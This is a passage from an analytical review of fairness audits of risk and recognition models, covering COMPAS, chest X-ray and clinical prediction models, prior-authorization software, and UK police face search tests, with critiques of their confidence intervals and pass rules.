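Cherian and Candès then audited COMPAS across subgroups defined by race, sex and age. They first tested the developer's claim of equal PPVs and found, with 90% confidence, that the PPV was at least 1.9 points higher for Black than for white defendants. Simultaneous intervals for 58 subgroups supported the claim for several groups of Black defendants, but not all. PPV tended to be higher for younger men than for white defendants as a whole.

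For false positives, they used records on 6,781 people and flagged groups whose rate was more than 5 points above the average. (The paper gives the number of groups in this test as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) Among Black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young. The procedure also flagged nearly every other subgroup under 25, so young people were more likely to get a false positive, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

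COMPAS also had disparities in positive predictive value (PPV), the measure its developer preferred. Three groups had a PPV more than 5 points below the average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. ProPublica had already estimated from the original data that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who gave a woman's score the same weight as a man's would have overestimated her risk, and could not have learned of the mistake from either side's argument about race.

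### Empirical likelihood

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method that computes confidence intervals without resampling. The method starts by giving every record the same weight. For each candidate value of a group's disparity, it finds the smallest change in the weights that makes the weighted data match that value. Candidates that need less reweighting are more plausible, and the interval contains every candidate for which the change is below a cut-off taken from the chi-square distribution. A variant measures the change by squared distance, which gives a formula that a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

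In 2,000 simulated audits per setting, with test sets of 2,000 to 8,000 records, the main version's 95% regions covered the true disparities 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. With 4,000 records and 10 groups, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with the main version and about two seconds with the fast version.

These results are a smaller advance for auditors than they appear. The comparison used Cherian and Candès's unscaled bootstrap, which they had already replaced with a better version. Speed is rarely a problem in a single audit, since their method took less than a second on the COMPAS data. The coverage experiments had at most 10 groups, and in the smallest case, with about 200 records per group, the fast version's coverage had already fallen to 91%. The flagging experiment had two groups. None of the experiments tested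 dozens of subgroups with a few people each. In such small groups, the method has the same weakness as the Wald interval, because if a model made no errors in a group, reweighting the records cannot produce any.

Tang and colleagues apply the method to COMPAS and report a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points for the gap in PPV between Black and white defendants. They conclude that the gap is statistically significant. However, an interval calculated from ProPublica's counts that allows for sampling error in both groups is 0.0 to 7.7 points, nearly twice as wide, so the evidence for a gap is borderline. Treating the white PPV as known exactly gives the narrower interval, but that PPV is estimated from only 854 flagged defendants.

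Their certification rule is also much more lenient than Cherian and Candès's. They issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval includes zero, which is more likely with a small test set because the interval is wider. Cherian and Candès certify a group only when the confidence limit shows that its disparity is within the margin.

Both methods still found a low PPV for women under 25, which makes that result more credible. Tang and colleagues also flagged Black men under 25, because their PPV was more than one point above that of white defendants. This is compatible with the high false positive rates that Cherian and Candès found among young Black defendants, since a higher base rate can raise both PPV and the false positive rate. A high PPV means that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were right more often, so an auditor who saw only the word "flagged" could easily misread it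 as evidence of more false alarms.

### What arrest records can show

The COMPAS data can show how well the score predicted new arrests in one county over two years, provided the records are accurate. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal histories and found errors in 3.75% of them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a larger problem. ProPublica had left out people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been rearrested. As a result, the data contained over 40% more recidivists than it should have, and the recidivism rate was 45.1% instead of 36.2%.

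This error does not change ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate depends only on people who were not rearrested, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. It does change the other side's figure, PPV, which depends on the base rate. If COMPAS flagged the surplus recidivists as often as the others, the identity implies that the overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. The original figure's 95% interval, 60% to 63%, did not account for this error.

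Even correct arrest records would not show who committed a crime. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures then available, so some people counted as false positives probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the base rates, PPVs and error rates in the tables above could differ from the true ones.

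## Retrospective audits of clinical models

Auditors of clinical models usually run a trained model on a test set of existing hospital records and calculate the results separately by sex, age, race or type of insurance. This is inexpensive, exposes no patient to an untested model, and can cover hundreds of thousands of people. But every error rate depends on what doctors recorded, which was central to the dispute over an influential study of chest X-rays.

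### The chest X-ray study

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, asked whether software that reads chest X-rays more often labels ill patients healthy if they belong to groups that already get worse care. They were concerned with triage, where patients labeled healthy would wait longer to see a doctor. They trained the same kind of neural network on each of three public X-ray collections and on all three combined, then tested each model on patients outside its training data.

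The labels came from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. An image was labelled "no finding" if the software extracted no disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of images with a disease that the model labelled "no finding". This is the false negative rate for disease, but the paper calls it a false positive rate because it treats "no finding" as the positive result. The same decision threshold applied to all groups.

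| Collection | Images | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | Women | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US National Institutes of Health) | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | 707,626 | Women | Under 20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR included race and insurance data. In that dataset, underdiagnosis rates were higher for Black and Hispanic patients, and for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of the affected groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

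Groups with high underdiagnosis rates generally had low rates of overdiagnosis, in which the model wrongly reports disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was selectively misclassifying these patients as healthy, since random noise would have raised both rates.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the group rates, but the intervals leave out sampling error. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points, tested all five versions on the same images, and based the interval on the variation between the five results. The intervals therefore reflect chance in training but not in which patients were in the test set. If all five versions missed the same 8 of 16 images from a small group, the interval would have no width, while a 95% Wilson interval, which accounts for sampling error, would run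 from 28% to 72%. The images are also not independent, because MIMIC-CXR has nearly six per patient.

Sampling error matters little for women as a whole, who supplied thousands of test images, but it could explain the reversed age pattern in ChestX-ray14. The paper cites only 37 relevant images of patients over 80 from that dataset, and with so few, the confidence interval around a rate of 50% would run from 35% to 65%.

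*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) also found a large age gap in a newer model trained on images and text. In the MIMIC data, the model's underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so sampling error cannot explain a gap of that size.

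### The dispute over thresholds and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study's design could not show whether the 2021 models were biased. They did not claim that the models were fair.

One objection was that a shared threshold produces unequal error rates whenever disease rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of images of white, Asian and Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women. A model with accurate probabilities will therefore call more of the younger women's X-rays clear, which raises their underdiagnosis rate and lowers their overdiagnosis rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed this same pattern to selective underdiagnosis, but auditors cannot tell from the pattern alone whether the model is biased or the shared threshold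 produced it.

The more serious objection is that the labels may be biased. Suppose 100 women in a test set have a disease, and radiologists missed it in 20 of them. A model that reproduces the radiologists' habits will find the other 80 and call these 20 healthy. Measured against the records, its underdiagnosis rate is zero, although the true rate is 20%. A better model that finds the disease in all 100 women appears to raise 20 false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the training and test data were random splits of the same records, so they shared any such bias. Testing a model against these records could therefore hide a real gap between groups or show a large one where none exists.

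Developers can correct for differences in base rates by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but if doctors mislabelled one group's images more often, the main remedy is to have experts relabel the images. Even without bias, the labels contain many errors. In one comparison with radiologists' own annotations, CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement.

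Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) separately objected in the same journal that other differences between the groups could produce the gaps (*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*).

The 2021 paper had already answered some of these points. It argued that hospitals should want equal underdiagnosis rates even when base rates differ, because a missed patient loses care whatever the reason. Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise those rates, but it might widen the gaps in overdiagnosis, would require the hospital to know each patient's group, and would be hard to do accurately for small groups. The paper also acknowledged that the labels probably reflected doctors' own underdiagnosis, and warned that models might amplify it. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had called such labels "silver" at best.

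These answers are more convincing about thresholds than about labels. If a hospital used the same threshold for every group, the additional missed patients would wait longer, whatever caused the gap. But counting those patients accurately requires correct labels. If radiologists missed more disease in some groups than in others, the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the published ones, or reversed.

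As with COMPAS, the comparison between groups depends on the measure chosen. Among patients the model labeled healthy, women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger people were less likely than older ones. A doctor could therefore rely more on a "no finding" result for a young woman, even though the model missed a larger share of young women who were ill.

### Recorded groups and discovered groups

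*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses 22,281 test images from an expanded version of CheXpert to audit a model that detects an enlarged heart. It reports sampling intervals for each group. The table gives its results as percentages, with half the width of each 95% interval.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22,281 | 87 ± 1 | 47 ± 2 | 94 ± 0 |
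| White patients | 12,635 | 87 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | 94 ± 1 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 83 ± 2 | 60 ± 6 | 89 ± 2 |
| Asian patients | 2,418 | 86 ± 1 | 48 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 |
| Women | 9,127 | 87 ± 1 | 46 ± 3 | 93 ± 1 |
| Men | 13,134 | 88 ± 1 | 48 ± 2 | 94 ± 0 |

The model was least accurate for Black patients among the three racial groups, but it missed 40% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 57% of white patients'. Accuracy was lower for Black patients because the model gave them more false alarms and because more of them had the condition. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model served Black patients worst, and would not see that it missed more than half of all cases despite an overall accuracy of 87%.

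Newcombe's method gives a 17-point gap in sensitivity between Black and white patients, with an interval of about 11 to 23, so the data support a difference by race. The gap between men and women is 2 points, with an interval of about −2 to 6, so the data do not show that the model detects the condition better in men. Both intervals treat each image as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow if patients contributed several images.

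The way the X-ray was taken mattered almost as much as race. Sensitivity was 59% when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Many such factors never enter the records, so the paper also searches for groups by algorithm:

1. A general-purpose image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
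2. A clustering method combines these numbers with the audited model's own predictions and sorts a set of validation images into 15 groups.
3. The same method assigns each test image to one of the groups.
4. The auditor compares each group's error rates with those of all the other images, using a Bonferroni correction.

Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the 17 groups based on recorded attributes. After correction, 7 of the discovered groups and 6 of the recorded-attribute groups each differed significantly in sensitivity from everyone outside the group.

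The most alarming result was for a group that included many men with a high body mass index. The model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, and the confidence interval's upper limit of 20% was far below the overall sensitivity of 47%. In another group, sensitivity was 39%, but the interval of 21% to 57% included the overall rate, so the apparent shortfall could be due to chance.

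Part of the wider spread comes from the method. The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it tends to put images with high scores together, and such a group will have high sensitivity and low specificity. In the group with 98% sensitivity, specificity was only 2% because the model reported an enlarged heart in almost every image. The group's AUROC of 0.67 is better evidence of a problem because it shows that the model also ranked these images poorly.

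In a test with artificial marks added to the images, the method found all four combinations of two marks. On the real images, replacing the general-purpose image model with a medical one produced similar gaps but different groups. The groups can therefore help decide which images a specialist should examine, but they are not a fixed list of the patients for whom the model performs poorly.

The paper also retrained the model using one discovered group, in which pacemakers were common. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemaker annotations. There were only 200 of these images, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the improvement, so this is weak evidence that the retraining worked.

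### Prior authorization

American insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their own company's software for reviewing these requests. The software recommends approval or escalation to a human reviewer, never denial. They compared its recommendations with trained nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted any disagreement as an error. Before looking at group differences, they set a tolerance margin of ±5 percentage points.

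| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.8 to 3.7) |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status, judged by insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | 0.1 (−2.6 to 2.8) |

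The point estimates of the gaps for sex, age and race are almost identical, which suggests that the software performs equally well across all three. The confidence intervals support this for sex and age, but less clearly for race, which was recorded in only 13% of cases. The width of the interval for race implies that the smaller racial group had about 170 cases, and so only about a dozen errors.

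Selvaraj and colleagues called the race result inconclusive, although its interval in the table still lies just inside the margin, which by the simplest rule would show that the gap is small. They had also required an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and for race the chance was 51%. Adjusting for the insurer's guideline and one other patient characteristic moved the interval's limits as far as −5.8 and 5.7, beyond the margin in both directions. Their caution was justified, because declaring the software fair would have depended on a fraction of a point and a dozen errors.

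Even in its clearer results, the audit adds together wrongful approvals, which mostly cost the insurer money, and unnecessary escalations, which delay the patient's treatment. One group could therefore face more delays than another with the same total.

### Intensive care

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) used data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death within 30 days. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR. The model's AUROC was 0.897 on a test set of 9,806 patients.

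The audit covered 18 groups. It flagged a group if its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure, or if its average predicted risk differed from its observed death rate by more than 2 percentage points. The table shows the five flagged groups and three others.

| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) | Predicted minus observed risk, in points | Flagged for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 0.853 (0.829 to 0.875) | −0.3 | AUROC |
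| Mixed medical and surgical unit | 1,559 | 0.857 (0.830 to 0.881) | −0.5 | AUROC |
| Black | 895 | 0.906 (0.872 to 0.936) | 2.4 | Calibration |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 0.914 (0.898 to 0.929) | −3.0 | Calibration |
| Other types of unit | 819 | 0.911 (0.859 to 0.950) | 2.2 | Calibration |
| Medical unit | 1,862 | 0.867 (0.846 to 0.887) | −0.7 | Not flagged |
| Hispanic | 348 | 0.878 (0.808 to 0.937) | 0.7 | Not flagged |
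| Asian | 272 | 0.881 (0.827 to 0.931) | −1.8 | Not flagged |

The audit flagged groups on point estimates alone, and using the confidence intervals would change several of the results. For patients aged 80 or over, the whole interval lies below the overall AUROC, so the model almost certainly ranks their risks less accurately than those of patients in general. But the interval includes 0.867, the cut-off for a flag, so the data do not show that the shortfall exceeds the audit's margin. The same is true of the mixed unit. The medical unit was not flagged because its AUROC was 0.0004 above the cut-off, although its interval is similar to those of the two flagged groups.

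The absence of a flag is even less informative for small groups. Only about 28 of the Hispanic patients died, so the model's AUROC for Hispanic patients is uncertain and could be as low as 0.81.

The paper gives no intervals for the calibration gaps, but they can be estimated roughly from the group sizes and death rates. For Black patients, the interval is about 0.7 to 4.2 points, so the model probably overestimated their risk. But Ismukhamedova and colleagues did not correct for testing many groups, and a Bonferroni correction for 18 groups widens the interval to about −0.2 to 5.1 points, which includes zero. For Asian patients, whom the audit did not flag, the uncorrected interval is about −6 to 2 points, so the gap could be well beyond the 2-point limit.

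Ismukhamedova and colleagues called these results exploratory and recommended recalibrating the model for the two flagged racial groups before any hospital used it. The data support checking those groups again with more patients, but they don't justify assuming that the model is safe for the other groups. The audit also omits group error rates at a decision threshold. A hospital would have to flag 37% of all patients to catch 90% of deaths, and the published results do not show how the missed 10% would be distributed across groups.

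### Thirteen reinjuries

Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, followed 96 young adults with unstable ankles for two years, during which 28 men and 13 women injured the ankle again. Their main model ranked risks about equally well within each sex, with an AUROC of 0.77 for men and 0.78 for women. But with the same threshold for both sexes, it identified 26 of the 28 men and only 8 of the 13 women.

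The false negative rates were 7% for men and 38% for women. Newcombe's method gives a confidence interval of 5 to 58 percentage points for the gap. The model probably missed a larger share of cases in women, but the true gap could be small or very large. A different result for one woman with the condition would change the women's rate by nearly 8 points.

Hwang and colleagues then gave each sex its own threshold and measured the effect with the equalized-odds gap, the larger of the differences between the sexes in false negative rate and false positive rate. The gap fell by 57%, from 38 points (confidence interval 21 to 67) to 16 (4 to 43), but the intervals leave the size of the improvement very uncertain. For two other models fitted to the same people, the gap fell by only 44% and 13%.

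The lower limit of 4 points does not prove that a disparity remained, because the equalized-odds gap is an absolute value, which biases it upwards in small samples. Hwang and colleagues reported the small number of injured women and said the model needed testing on new patients before doctors used it.

### Gaps that change over time

A confidence interval from a test set applies to the period when the hospital collected the data. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, examined how models perform after that period, using 1,739,666 operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance by race and sex every three months from 2014 to 2023. They compared the original models with versions that they recalibrated whenever overall calibration worsened.

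Even at the start, some comparisons were imprecise because only 8% of the operations were on women. Sensitivity for pneumonia was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men, with a confidence interval of 1 to 34 points lower. Sensitivity for deaths was 9 points higher for women, but the interval ran from 22 points lower to 21 points higher, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

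The pneumonia model then became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved the results for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Recalibration returned this gap to near its starting level in the readmission model, partly reversed the widening in the death model, and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

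In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women shrank only because calibration worsened for men while staying stable for women. Davis and colleagues recalibrated the model on all patients together, which helped men more and left a wider gap. An auditor who tracked only the gap would have preferred the original model. Monitoring therefore has to include each group's error rates and calibration as well as the difference between groups.

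Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. By race, they could compare only Black and white patients, because the other groups became too small when divided into quarters. If 1.7 million operations are too few, a single hospital will have to combine several years of data for its smaller groups, so it will notice changes later.

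### What records can show about harm

Retrospective records can show which patients a model would have missed at a particular threshold and whether it would have missed patients in one group more often, but not what a doctor would have done with the prediction. A missed enlarged heart harms a patient only if the doctor relies on the software and nobody else notices the problem, and a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. Of the audited models, only the prior-authorization software was already in routine use, and its audit counted disagreements with nurses but did not measure how long patients waited or whether their health suffered.

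The records also omit some of the cases a model misses. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) describes how datasets can label patients as free of a disease because nobody tested them for it. If such a patient has the disease and the model fails to flag them, the audit counts the prediction as correct. A group with poor access to testing could therefore have a misleadingly low false negative rate.

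Patients who leave a health system create a similar problem. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, built a model from the records of 6,940 patients at one American health system. They included patients who had a recorded heart problem or stroke within three years, but included patients without one only if a later visit confirmed it. This rule excluded people who stayed healthy and moved away, but not people who had a heart attack after four months and never returned. This resembles the error in ProPublica's data, where uneven follow-up inflated the rearrest rate. If one group is more likely to change insurers or lose contact with its doctors, its recorded base rate and the model's PPV for it could be too high. A stroke treated at another hospital might also be missing from the records.

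To measure harm directly, a hospital would have to follow patients after doctors start using the model and record, for each group, how many of the patients the model missed were treated late and what happened to them.

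## A controlled test: face search in the UK Police National Database

Audits of court and hospital records can be no more accurate than the records. In a laboratory test of face search, the testers know every right answer because they take the photographs and decide whose faces go into the database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran such a test on the software that police across the country use to identify suspects, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* in December 2025. The laboratory found very large gaps between groups, but under its rule for calling a system fair, a system can pass because evidence is lacking.

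### Searches, thresholds and false positives

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. An officer uploads a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. An algorithm made by Cognitec scores every stored photograph for similarity to the probe, then lists the highest-scoring photographs above a match threshold. A trained operator checks the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

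The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 60 Black women, 51 Black men and 168 white people. It searched 3,914 of these photographs against a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. For each of these searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any candidate the algorithm returned was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The laboratory also ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own reference photograph in the database, to measure how often the algorithm missed it.

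| Threshold | Right person missed | False positives: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A buyer who asked only how often the algorithm finds the right person would have missed these gaps. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%), and the result was almost identical in every group. The groups differed in searches where the right person was not among the images searched.

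A false positive in this kind of search harms the person in the database whom the algorithm lists as a possible suspect, not the person in the probe image, whom the police have not identified. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the rates in the table are a reasonable guide to who gets wrongly listed. The laboratory also estimated this directly. If probe images followed the pattern of recent arrests, Black women would appear in about 1% of probes but make up 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7, and 4% with no threshold. Some of the excess comes from the test database, which had equal numbers of images from six groups, but the threshold more than doubled the excess.

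### Why the person is the unit

The 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 volunteers, about ten each, so searches for the same volunteer are not independent, just as repeated hospital admissions of the same patient are not. A simple remedy is to calculate a rate for each volunteer, average those rates within each group, and calculate the standard error from the variation between volunteers.

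For Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the published standard error is 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 9.9% plus or minus 5.1 points, or about 5% to 15%. Treating the group's roughly 590 searches as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points and an interval of about 7.5% to 12.3%. The larger published standard error implies that those searches carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

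The same formula fails for white volunteers. Their rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, which gives an interval of −0.04% to 0.12%, and a rate cannot be negative. A group's average equals its standard error when only one member has a rate above zero, so these figures, with the breakdown by sex, suggest that all the false positives among white volunteers came from one woman. For 1 person out of 168, the exact interval for the share of white people who would have any false positive across about ten photographs is 0.02% to 3.3%. The rate per search cannot be higher than this share. Even 3.3% is below the lower limit of the interval for Black women, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

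The size of the ratio is much less certain. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. That matches the published rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, but the 0.1% reflects a single false positive for one white woman. Without that error, the ratio would have been infinite. The difference of 9.8 percentage points, with an interval of about 5 to 15, is a better summary.

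The National Physical Laboratory did not correct for multiple tests because it considered this unnecessary. It was right about the gaps by ethnicity and the gap between Black women and Black men, which had P values below 0.001. The overall gap between women and men (P = 0.025), most of which is due to Black women, would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons of false positive rates.

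### Zero errors among 60 people

At a threshold of 0.9, nobody had a false positive. But with only 60 Black women in the test, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper limit on the share of Black women who would have at least one false positive across a similar set of photographs is:

1 − 0.025^(1/60) = 6%

The test is therefore compatible with a system that would wrongly match about one Black woman in 17. For the 168 white volunteers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2.2%. Using the 590 searches as the sample size would lower the limit for Black women to 0.6%, but it would overstate the number of women tested by a factor of ten. To lower the limit to 1%, the laboratory would need to test about 370 Black women and find no false positives.

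A threshold of 0.9 also shifts the disparity to missed matches. The algorithm failed to find the right person in 17% of searches for Black men (11% to 23%), compared with 1% for Asian men. A missed match rarely harms the person in the photograph, but it can leave a crime unsolved, and it may matter a great deal when police are trying to identify a missing or dead person.

### "Not statistically significant" as a pass mark

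The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if results do not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people affected. The significance criterion amounts to the optimist's presumption that Himmelreich and colleagues described. It makes a system more likely to pass when fewer people are tested. The laboratory notes that real differences would have been harder to detect with a smaller group of volunteers.

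At 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white people had none, but the laboratory did not test this difference because it was "too small to be assessed as statistically significant". That rate is about seven false positives for Black women, out of eight or nine in the whole test. If the seven came from different women, the confidence interval would be roughly 0.4% to 2%, which is good evidence of a disparity. If they all came from one woman, the interval would run from below zero to 3.6%, and the result would be inconclusive. The published figures do not include the number of women affected, which an auditor would need to tell these cases apart.

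The choice of test makes the rule even more lenient. The laboratory compared groups using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between their average rates by its standard error. The result must be about 2 or more to be significant. If one Black woman has false positives and no white person does, the result is exactly 1, whether the system mistakes her for someone else once or every time. At least four of the 60 Black women would have to be affected for the difference from a group with no false positives to be significant.

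A tolerance margin would avoid this. If the police had decided in advance that no group's false positive rate should exceed 1%, Cognitec's algorithm would clearly fail at 0.8, where the lower confidence limit for Black women is about 5%. At 0.9, where the upper limit is 6%, the result would be inconclusive and the laboratory would need more volunteers.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test claims only that the algorithm has settings at which there is no significant demographic variation.

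The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores therefore gave no missed or false matches in any group.

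This result is impressive, but the laboratory found the error-free range by looking at the scores from this test. A threshold chosen from that range will produce no errors on the same photographs, so a fair check would apply it to new people. The test included only 60 Black women, so the upper limit on the share who would have a false positive is 6%, as it was for Cognitec at 0.9. The same limit applies to the share whose correct match the algorithm would miss.

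At a threshold of 2,010, the algorithm's overall false positive rate was 5%. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.2 points. The laboratory compared all six groups defined by ethnicity and sex and found no significant difference (P = 0.068). The confidence interval for the gap between Black and white women is 0.8 to 11 points, which excludes zero, but it would include zero after a correction for the 15 possible pairs of groups. The finding is therefore inconclusive and does not show an absence of bias. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the algorithm missed 9.8% of correct matches for Black women and 4.7% for Black men, and the laboratory found this difference significant.

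Idemia's algorithm is nevertheless very probably an improvement. When its overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.5% for white people. Cognitec's algorithm, with an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for white people. Idemia's false positive rate also fell quickly as the threshold rose, halving about every 145 points between 1,860 and 2,343. If that continued, the rate at 3,500, in the middle of the error-free range, would be about 1 in 25,000 searches. This extrapolation is for all groups combined, so it does not show how the errors would be divided between them.

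The photographs police use in practice could also narrow the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect matches. The test images were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras and doorbell cameras. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold.

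### Seven false alerts from three people

Police also use live systems, which compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used them, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) tested one such system on video of the same 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, among ordinary crowds.

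With a watchlist of 180,000 images and a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the system gave seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks, involving three people. The average false-alert rate for the 60 Black women was 0.83%, which is consistent with one woman setting off an alert on five of her ten walks. One Black man and one Asian man set off the other two alerts.

The laboratory declared the system equitable at this threshold because the variation was not statistically significant, but also wrote that there were too few alerts to reveal any variation. As in the Cognitec test, any difference that was not significant automatically counted as equitable. The exact confidence interval for 1 affected woman out of 60 runs from 0.04% to 9%.

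To judge the practical consequences, the laboratory used College of Policing guidance, which suggests fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. A watchlist a tenth as long, with 18,000 images, should give about a tenth as many false alerts. With that list, the expected rate for Black women at a threshold of 50 is 2.7 per 1,000, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable. At 55 the rate is 0.8 per 1,000, just inside the guidance, but its standard error is also 0.8, so even the usual rough formula gives an upper limit of about 2.5 per 1,000. At 61 and above there were no false alerts, but the exact upper limit is 6%, so the rate with the shorter watchlist could still be as high as 6 per 1,000.

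Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 cut false alerts from 21 to 7, which supports the claim that the stricter setting makes mistakes rarer. But the test cannot show that the remaining mistakes fall evenly across groups, or that the rate for Black women is within the guidance. The Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight tests also used the same set of volunteers, as did a 2023 test of an NEC system, so their results are not independent evidence about Black women in general.

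### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The police had known about the bias in the Cognitec algorithm for more than a year before the results were published. Wilding and Boffey established from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

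At 25,000 searches a month, a fall of that size would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. This figure doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a list of candidates counts as a potential match whether or not the right person is on it. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the same were true of operational searches, most of the lists that disappeared would have contained only innocent people. But operational photographs are poorer, which lowers the scores of correct matches too, so the real loss was probably greater than 7%. The police could have measured it by checking, for each group, how many of the lost candidates later turned out to be the right person.

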